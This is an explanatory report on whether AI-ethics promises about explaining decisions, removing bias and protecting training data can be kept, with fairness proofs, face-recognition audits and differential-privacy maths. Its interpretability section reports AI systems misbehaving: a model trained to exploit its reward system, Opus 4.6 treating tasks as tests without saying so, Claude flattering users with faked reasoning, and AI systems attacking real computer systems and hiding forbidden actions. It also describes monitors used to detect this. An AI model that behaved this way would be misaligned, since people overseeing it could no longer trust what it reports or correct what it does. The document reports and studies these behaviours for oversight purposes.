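In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that they can now understand most neurons directly in models with up to trillions of parameters. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The same summary quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who put the understood share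 of a leading model's workings at under 0.01%. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, researchers would need to know far more than what each neuron responds to before they could explain why billions of parameters produced a particular loan recommendation.

### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something less ambitious. They took two copies of a language model and trained one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The score is

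1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, h̄ the average activation and E an average over many texts. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. This measures how much of the numerical variation survives the trip through English, which is a different thing from the share of the model's behaviour that the text explains.

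The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. There they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

The tool also found signs that Opus 4.6 was treating a task as a test without saying so in its output. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in a sample of real coding sessions. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model's written output never mentioned being in a test. But the tool missed some cases, and on one evaluation it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's output did, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

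In a harder trial, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its reward system. Agents with the translation tool could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents.

The main drawback is that the descriptions often make false claims about the text, and further training did not reduce the error rate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have nothing to compare with claims about the model's hidden reasoning. Nobody therefore knows the error rate for those claims, which matter most. Because the tool is itself a language model, it could infer a plausible story that was never in the activation.

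The tool also requires a lot of computation. Training it for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, took 16 high-end chips a day and a half for the main stage alone. The tool then uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so translating the 15,000-token loan file at a single layer would produce 7.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten thousand tokens of input.

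Other tools do narrower jobs with less computation. A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations, such as a sign that a user is seeking forbidden help. It adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published ways to make probes ready for production that month. A probe can flag a problem but can't give the reasons for a recommendation. The Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, is somewhere in between. It uses one fixed calculation per layer, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it in October in *Circuits Updates*.

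### The goal of 2025 and the change of course

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years the field would have a true "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose faults in even very advanced models. At the time, recent results on circuits seemed to put the field on the verge of success.

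In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities substantially over the past year. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made the change partly because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the causes needed urgent investigation. Lindsey also wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating the model's activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic's production monitors now build on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

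Google DeepMind's team had already made much the same change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where they could measure progress in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the best-resourced teams in the field gave up complete explanation as their main aim within about a year of each other.

Amodei's target has not yet failed, because its date has not arrived and a tool could detect most problems without explaining everything. But a detector that is not yet fit to be the main defence is still some way from detecting problems "reliably". The change in research focus matters more for the 2018 promises to give people reasons, because the teams best placed to supply those reasons for language models are now working mainly on something else.

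### IBM's test applied to a language model

Today, the bank could most easily explain what went into the loan recommendation. It can keep an exact record of the instructions it gave the model, the application file and anything the model looked up. The record leaves out what the model learned in training, but it comes close to meeting IBM's softer wording, which requires firms to be able to explain "what went into" a recommendation.

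The bank could also test whether a particular item made a difference by running the model fifty times with the colleague's note and fifty times without it. If the model advises declining 45 times with the note and 20 times without, the note mattered. This is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed, with a frequency in place of a single score. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals or trust in its chain of thought. However, someone has to guess which items to test, and the results can be fragile. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, small details of the prompt changed how Opus 4.6 answered, and the effect did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

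A loan officer can also check the model's stated reasons against the accounts, such as a claim that revenue fell for three years. A fall in revenue may justify refusing the loan, but it does not show why the model advised refusal. The recommendation could have been based on the owner's surname even if the explanation about revenue is sound.

No current language model meets IBM's stricter demand, for the reasons behind the decision. The chain of thought may omit the decisive factor, and the tools for examining a model's internals produce hypotheses that researchers must confirm by other means. An article on IBM's own site, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, reports that Claude "sometimes fakes its logic to agree with a user". The promise remains unmet, but no one has proved that a complete and faithful explanation of a language model is impossible. Taken literally, Rometty's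 rule would keep current language models off the market.

A narrower version of the rule is still workable. Amodei notes that opacity is a legal barrier to using such models in mortgage assessments. A bank can avoid this barrier by using the language model to extract the figures from the file, having staff check them, and making the decision with a readable scorecard. The explanation then covers everything that determined the outcome.

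Outsiders can study a language model slightly more easily than a bank's private credit model, because anyone with access can vary a prompt and compare the answers. But they can see less of the reasoning than before, because the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the 2026 hint tests showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Outsiders can examine the activations only if the model is open-weight or the developer gives permission.

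## Removing bias from data and models

An explanation can reveal that a model uses race, as the counterfactuals for law students did in the experiment by Wachter and colleagues, but it doesn't fix the model. Google promised only to try to fix bias, while Deutsche Telekom expected "bias free" algorithms. How much of this was feasible depends on what "bias" means, because people use the word for at least three different faults, and fixing one can cause another.

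### Three meanings of bias

A sample is unrepresentative if it includes too few of the people the system will be used on. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so software could fail badly on darker faces and still get a high score on either.

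Data can also accurately record an unequal world. A model that learns from ordinary text will associate some jobs with men and others with women. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) cites an earlier finding that these associations track real gender gaps in the workforce. Collecting more text of the same kind would not remove the associations, because the text describes the world correctly.

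Finally, a model can make more mistakes, or more harmful ones, for one group than for another. These unequal errors depend on what the model does with the data, so inspecting the data alone cannot reveal them.

It is very hard for a dataset about people to avoid all three. Suppose a lender has complete and accurate records in which one group defaults on loans more often because its members earn less. The sample is representative, but it reflects that income inequality. If the lender edits the records until the default rates match, they become inaccurate, and a model trained on them will misjudge real applicants. With unedited records, any model that predicts default imperfectly will differ between the groups on at least one common measure of error, as the formula below shows.

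Changing the mix of people in the training data doesn't solve the problem. If the sample matches the population, it contains few members of small minorities, so the model learns less about them. Including equal numbers from each group produces a sample that doesn't reflect how common the groups are. Somebody also has to decide which groups to count. Most studies of face recognition use a few broad categories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, and nobody knows whether accuracy differs between, for example, Vietnamese and Korean people.

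### Why fairness measures conflict

The best-known dispute about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool with equally reliable ratings must have unequal error rates whenever the groups reoffend at different rates and its predictions are imperfect.

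The proof needs four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

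In a group of N people, Np will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. Another N(1 − p) people will not reoffend, and the tool wrongly flags N(1 − p)FPR of those. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.8, for instance, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. So

N(1 − p) × FPR = Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives

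FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A group's false-positive rate equals the odds that a member will reoffend, multiplied by the number of wrong flags per correct flag and by the share of reoffenders that the tool catches. If two groups have different odds of reoffending but the other two factors are the same, their false-positive rates must differ.

Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in both:

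| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| **False-positive rate** | **20%** | **6.7%** |

In both groups, 80% of the tool's flags are correct, and the tool flags 80% of reoffenders. But people who will not reoffend are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

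The tool's designers can equalise the false-positive rates only by making the tool worse in another respect. Lowering group A's rate to 6.7% with the same PPV would mean missing 73% of the group's reoffenders. If the designers instead raised group B's rate to 20%, only 57% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend.

In COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing the two groups' false-positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable for both would mean failing to flag around 70% of black defendants who reoffended.

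*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability, such as the risk of reoffending. It set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of people given a 30% risk reoffend. People who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not. A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

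When base rates are equal, a system can meet all three fairness conditions and still be useless, for example by giving everyone the same score. A system can nearly meet all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software, so a court that stopped using software would face the same limits.

### Choosing a measure

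A court or company arguably doesn't need to satisfy every fairness measure at once. It can decide which kind of unfairness does the most harm in its own case and control that one. Wrongly flagging someone as high-risk is a grave injustice if the flag leads to jail, but if it leads to an offer of support, the people who lose out are those the tool misses.

This reply is sound, and the formula leaves considerable room for compromise. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases the best option is to let PPV differ between groups, for example by using different score cutoffs. For COMPAS, even a small departure from equal PPV allows a wide range of error rates. Designers can therefore shrink the gap they care about most, although the theorems rule out full equality on every measure.

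With separate cutoffs for each race, two defendants with the same score can get different ratings because of their race, which many people would call bias. Someone has to defend that choice, and the disagreement cannot be settled with statistics. So a company that promises a "fair" system without naming a measure of fairness has not yet promised anything that a test could confirm.

The base rates may be wrong. COMPAS data record only known reoffending, and US police at the time solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the records will distort the difference between the groups. A tool could then look fair by every measure in the data but be unfair in reality, or the reverse. Better modelling cannot fix this, because the data omit undetected offences.

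### Facial analysis: a repair that worked

Removing bias is much easier in some tasks. Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set of parliamentarians' faces, balanced by gender and skin type, and used it to test commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They misclassified darker-skinned women between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

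The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps. The gap here is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups that each program handled worst and best:

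| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |

IBM released its new version in 66 days, and the other two companies took about six months. Overall error also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so reducing bias did not make any of the systems less accurate overall. The companies had no access to the test photographs between the two audits, so they could not have trained their models on them.

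Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company, were not in the first audit and did much worse when tested in August 2018. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. There are no earlier figures for these two, so the comparison can't prove that public naming caused the other companies to improve. But Amazon, despite its size, was selling a product with a fault that its competitors had reduced within months.

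The audit also showed why a company's own figures can be hard to rely on. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, while the outside auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the cases that its software classified with at least 99% confidence.

More varied training data probably accounted for much of the reduction in bias, although the companies published few details. The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018) quotes an IBM blog post on the importance of ensuring that a system "is trained on balanced data, and rid of biases". IBM planned to release 36,000 face images spread equally across ethnicity, gender and age. But for a dataset called Diversity in Faces, it took photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to that use, and so reduced one harm by risking another that its principles also covered.

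The fairness theorems were not an obstacle because the programs could approach perfect prediction. Every photograph in the test had a correct label that better software could find. But a loan application does not settle whether the applicant will lose their job next year, so even software that extracts everything in the file cannot predict repayment perfectly.

### Face recognition since then

The repair did not automatically carry over to face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, found that rates of false positives, where the software matches two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches varied much less, often by factors below 3.

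The gaps were still large in March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' report describes NIST results in which the most accurate program wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best programs, the false-positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities remained in September 2026.

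These ratios are uncertain because small groups give noisy estimates, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or in the number of wrong labels. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial difference in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. A large ratio may matter little if errors are extremely rare for everyone, as when people unlock their own phones. But the ratios come from good photographs, and police often search with blurred or partly hidden faces, for which errors are far more common. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of black people, that followed mistaken face recognition matches.

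Some of the best developers have greatly reduced the disparity from one version of their software to the next, while others have left it unchanged or made it worse. This suggests the disparity depends partly on design. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that too few training images from one group can raise the similarity scores between its members, which leads to false matches even when the photographs are excellent.

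Two British tests show how much bias in facial recognition depends on the choice of software and settings. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory evaluated the Cognitec program that UK police used to search their national database of custody photographs. The testers searched about 180,000 images for 401 volunteers. The program returns a match only if its similarity score exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. For black women the figure was 9.9%.

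Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but left the program unequal at finding subjects who were in the database. It now found 98% of the Asian subjects, 91% of the white subjects and only 87% of the black subjects.

The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the program chosen for a new national service on the same image collection. The program made no errors for any group over a wide range of thresholds, an example of the perfect-prediction exception, at least on clear photographs. Differences returned at more extreme settings. At one very strict threshold, the program found 95.3% of black men but 90.2% of black women. The police will often search with footage from security cameras, so perfect laboratory results do not guarantee equal treatment in practice.

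The older program's problems lasted partly because of its users' decisions. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that the police database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had also successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

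### Word embeddings: hiding bias from the test

Language is a harder case, because a model needs to learn how people use words without learning all the prejudices that come with them. Early attempts to remove bias focused on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings can complete analogies by arithmetic, and one widely used set completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker".

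In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias along the direction from "she" to "he". If g is a direction of length one that represents gender and w is the embedding of a neutral word such as "nurse", the repair is

w′ = w − (w · g)g

The term w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender, and subtracting it reduces the lean to zero by this measure. This does not harm the embeddings' performance on standard tests of word similarity. A later method trained new embeddings that kept most gender information in a single number, which users could then discard.

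Gonen and Goldberg showed that most of the bias remained after both methods. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and had a program sort the debiased versions into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender bias for 92.5% of the words after the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, compared with 99.9% before it, and for 85.6% after the later method.

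Gonen and Goldberg then trained a classifier on 1,000 of the most biased words and used it to predict the original bias of another 4,000. It was right 88.9% of the time on the first method's embeddings and 96.5% on the second's. A program that screens job applications could therefore still learn to favour men based on the other words in their CVs, even if its designers had removed the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a program, so their results show that information about gender bias was still available, but not how much harm it would do.

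The methods reduced bias as their inventors had defined it, which satisfies the weak reading of a promise to mitigate bias. But anyone who measured bias only that way would have wrongly believed the problem was nearly solved.

### Language models

Modern language models show a similar split between obvious and hidden bias. Developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, partly to stop them from repeating stereotypes. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested what bias remained after this training. The researchers gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers, without mentioning race.

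The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict those speakers and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about black people directly, the more recent models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human ratings had improved the models' answers about race without removing their prejudice against the dialect. The newest model tested was GPT-4, which is long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current products. But a company that asks its model only direct questions about race could still miss the problem entirely.

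Bias can also favour the groups that people expect it to harm. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which job applicants to interview. In simplified tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the differences between groups. When the tests included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a demand for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring black applicants over white ones and women over men.

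Instructions did not reliably remove race and gender bias from models' hiring decisions, but changing the models' internals did. Karvonen and Marks found directions in the activations of open-weight models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. The remaining difference between groups was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The method closely resembles the debiasing of word embeddings, but the evidence is better because the researchers measured hiring decisions directly. That evidence covers only hiring decisions, however, and customers who reach a model through a company's website cannot use the method because they have no access to the activations.

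Audits have to cover each use separately because a model's bias in one task does not reliably predict its bias in another. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) gave models different personas and found only negligible, mostly random differences in their scores on exam questions. It found pronounced differences when models gave advice on negotiating a salary. A loan model has one output to check, but people ask a chatbot for thousands of kinds of help, and no company can test them all for every group of users.

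### What European law now asks for

The EU AI Act also moved from absolute to qualified requirements as it was drafted. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, Article 10 required the data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any large dataset could meet that standard. The version adopted in 2024 requires only that the data be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

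Even the original wording would not have guaranteed fairness, because complete and error-free data can still reflect an unequal world. Article 10 therefore also requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not specify which of the conflicting fairness metrics to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

A lender checking for bias cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows each applicant's ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, which IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates to 27 July 2026, extended the exception to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

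For high-risk systems, the new rule allows the processing only if it is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The provider must also secure the sensitive data, limit their reuse and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Some companies could previously say that privacy law prevented them from testing for discrimination, but that excuse is now much weaker.

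### How far companies could keep the promise

For predictions about people, the strong reading cannot be met as stated when the groups' base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. Both conditions usually hold for mortgages and crime prevention, two uses mentioned in Deutsche Telekom's foreword. In those cases, the company could not have delivered "bias free" algorithms through more effort or better data.

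In the weak sense of narrowing a gap on a named measure, removing bias has worked under test conditions for every kind of system discussed here, and also in deployed products, most clearly in facial analysis. For language models, the evidence of success comes mainly from experiments on particular tasks. The record of word embeddings is a reason to check a model's decisions as well as the measure the repair was designed to improve.

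Outsiders can check for bias more easily than they can check an explanation, provided they can use the system. The Gender Shades auditors needed only a set of photographs and the access that any paying developer had. They could not have done the same with a private credit model or a police database. Even regulators can miss a known fault. In December 2025, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said it had learned of the bias in the police software only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

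## Protecting personal data used in training

Google's 2018 pledge to "encourage architectures with privacy safeguards" was as loosely worded as its others, but privacy researchers had a widely accepted definition of privacy and a training method that provably meets it, a combination fairness researchers still lack.

### What a model can give away

A model can memorise parts of its training data, although it does not store the data the way a database does. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel, and the researchers did not have to bypass any safeguards. Most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

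Famous novels are all over the internet, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a private person's medical history. They do show that commercial products can contain long stretches of training text. Larger models also tend to memorise more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the largest Llama 2 model had memorised far more of *The Great Gatsby* than the smaller ones, though none had memorised much of *Orlando*.

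### A definition with a number in it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. It relies on randomness, which the privacy blogger Ted illustrates in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so a "yes" doesn't prove that a person uses drugs.

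The survey can still estimate the rate for the whole group. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which gives an estimate of about 30%.

The general definition compares two datasets, d and d′, that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M, such as a complete training run, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

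Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record. In the survey the limit is a factor of three, so ε is about 1.1. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and should be well below one divided by the number of records.

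Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a bank did or did not train its model on a certain applicant's file, and then gets to examine the model. If δ is small enough to ignore, Bayes' rule gives

probability of being right ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The same rule covers someone who starts with only a 10% suspicion that the file was used:

| ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
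|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

These upper limits hold even against an attacker who already knows every other record, so a real attacker will usually do worse. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports that the field regards ε = 1 as a strong guarantee for a machine learning model and ε = 10 as a reasonable one. However, at ε = 10 the proof rules out almost nothing. Such a model may still protect people well in practice, but only testing can show whether it does.

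### Training under a privacy budget

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, showed how to train neural networks within such a limit. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, meaning the change to the model's parameters that would best fit that example. It then moves the parameters by the average. The private version first clips each gradient g to a maximum length C:

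ḡ = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

With C = 1, a typical loan file whose gradient has length 0.8 keeps its full influence, while a very unusual file with length 5 shrinks to 1. The software then adds random noise to the sum over the batch of L examples:

g̃ = (1/L) × [Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I)]

Here N is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC in every parameter. No single file can change the sum by more than C, so the noise hides whether any one file was included. A pattern that thousands of files share changes the sum much more, so the noise doesn't hide it.

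Finally, the software tracks the total privacy loss. Every step that uses the data reveals a little more, and these losses accumulate, so researchers speak of a privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues' main advance was a tighter way to add up the losses. For 10,000 steps that each use 1% of the data, with σ = 4, the best earlier theorem guaranteed only ε = 9.34, while their method proved ε = 1.26. This lowers the ceiling on the even-odds guess from 99.99% to 78% without changing the training.

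### The price in quality

Google used this method to train a language model from scratch. The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, described a model with one billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of web pages, code and science articles as Google's Gemma 2 models. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team compared it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 (scores in per cent):

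| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the loss at roughly five years of progress. Some of that loss comes from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from privacy.

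*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checking the individual claims. VaultGemma got 39.5% right and Gemma 3 1B got 50.4%. A Gemma 2 model trained without differential privacy on the same data mixture as VaultGemma scored 50.3%, but it has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, though the real articles were written after OpenAI trained it.

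Differentially private training reduces a model's factual knowledge most because it is designed to prevent learning that depends on a few records. It restricts learning the date of an obscure treaty as much as a private person's diagnosis. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each one appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. The experiment was tiny, and VaultGemma knows some facts at ε = 2, so these thresholds would not carry over to a large training run.

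Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added during training to protect privacy spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model produces more false statements rather than less text. They also cite a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, which found that the loss of accuracy is uneven across groups. Keeping a promise on privacy could therefore make a company's promise on bias harder to keep.

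### What VaultGemma protects

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a few pages of text), not each person. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. Someone whose arrest appears in five sequences has a guarantee of only about ε = 10, because privacy losses add up across sequences. A single document could also appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

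The VaultGemma Team tested its differentially private model on about a million samples of training text and found no memorisation. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some of its training text, although the newer ones had memorised less because of other changes in how Google trained them. Companies can therefore reduce memorisation without differential privacy, but they then have only test results to rely on.

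There is no public sign that any leading model was trained with differential privacy. In November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Scaling up is hard partly because private training needs huge batches to offset the noise it adds. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. For a given amount of computation, the best private model is also much smaller than the best ordinary one.

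An option that takes less computation is to train a model normally on public text and add privacy only when fine-tuning it (training it further) on sensitive records. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented tools for companies that want to do this with their own data. A hospital could protect its patients' notes this way, but the guarantee would not cover people in the original training data. Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy less than private training from scratch. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without privacy and 31.6% at ε = 8. But the model had scored 32.9% before it saw the articles, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful from them.

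### Removing names

The oldest safeguard is to delete names and other identifying details before training. Software is getting better at finding these details. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that detects and masks personal information in text. Deleting such information is worth doing because a model cannot memorize a phone number that isn't in its training data.

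Details other than a name can also identify someone. A loan file without a name might still describe the only vet in a certain village, who went bankrupt in 2019. Anyone who knows the village can work out who that is. Ramesh and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that simple anonymisation "offers insufficient protection". Unlike differential privacy, it also sets no limit on what someone with outside knowledge can learn.

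### Federated learning

Google researchers introduced federated learning in 2016 to train models on data without collecting it. In the original version, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's typing and sends back only the resulting model changes, which a server combines. The raw text stays on the phone, but the finished model can still memorise parts of it, and the changes can carry information about it.

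Google combined federated learning with differential privacy in Gboard, its Android keyboard. By February 2024, Google Research had applied both to all of the keyboard's neural next-word models, more than 30 in total. The guarantees covered everything a user contributed, which protects people much better than covering single passages of text. But ε, which measures how much privacy could be lost, ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. An attacker who started with even odds on whether a person's data was used could become at most 73% certain with the best-protected model, but practically 100% certain with the worst.

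Users also had to trust Google to apply the protection, because they could not see what its servers did. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that Google now uses in production. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to servers with specially protected processors. These processors can decrypt the data only for programs that Google has listed in a public log, where outsiders can check that the code applies differential privacy as claimed.

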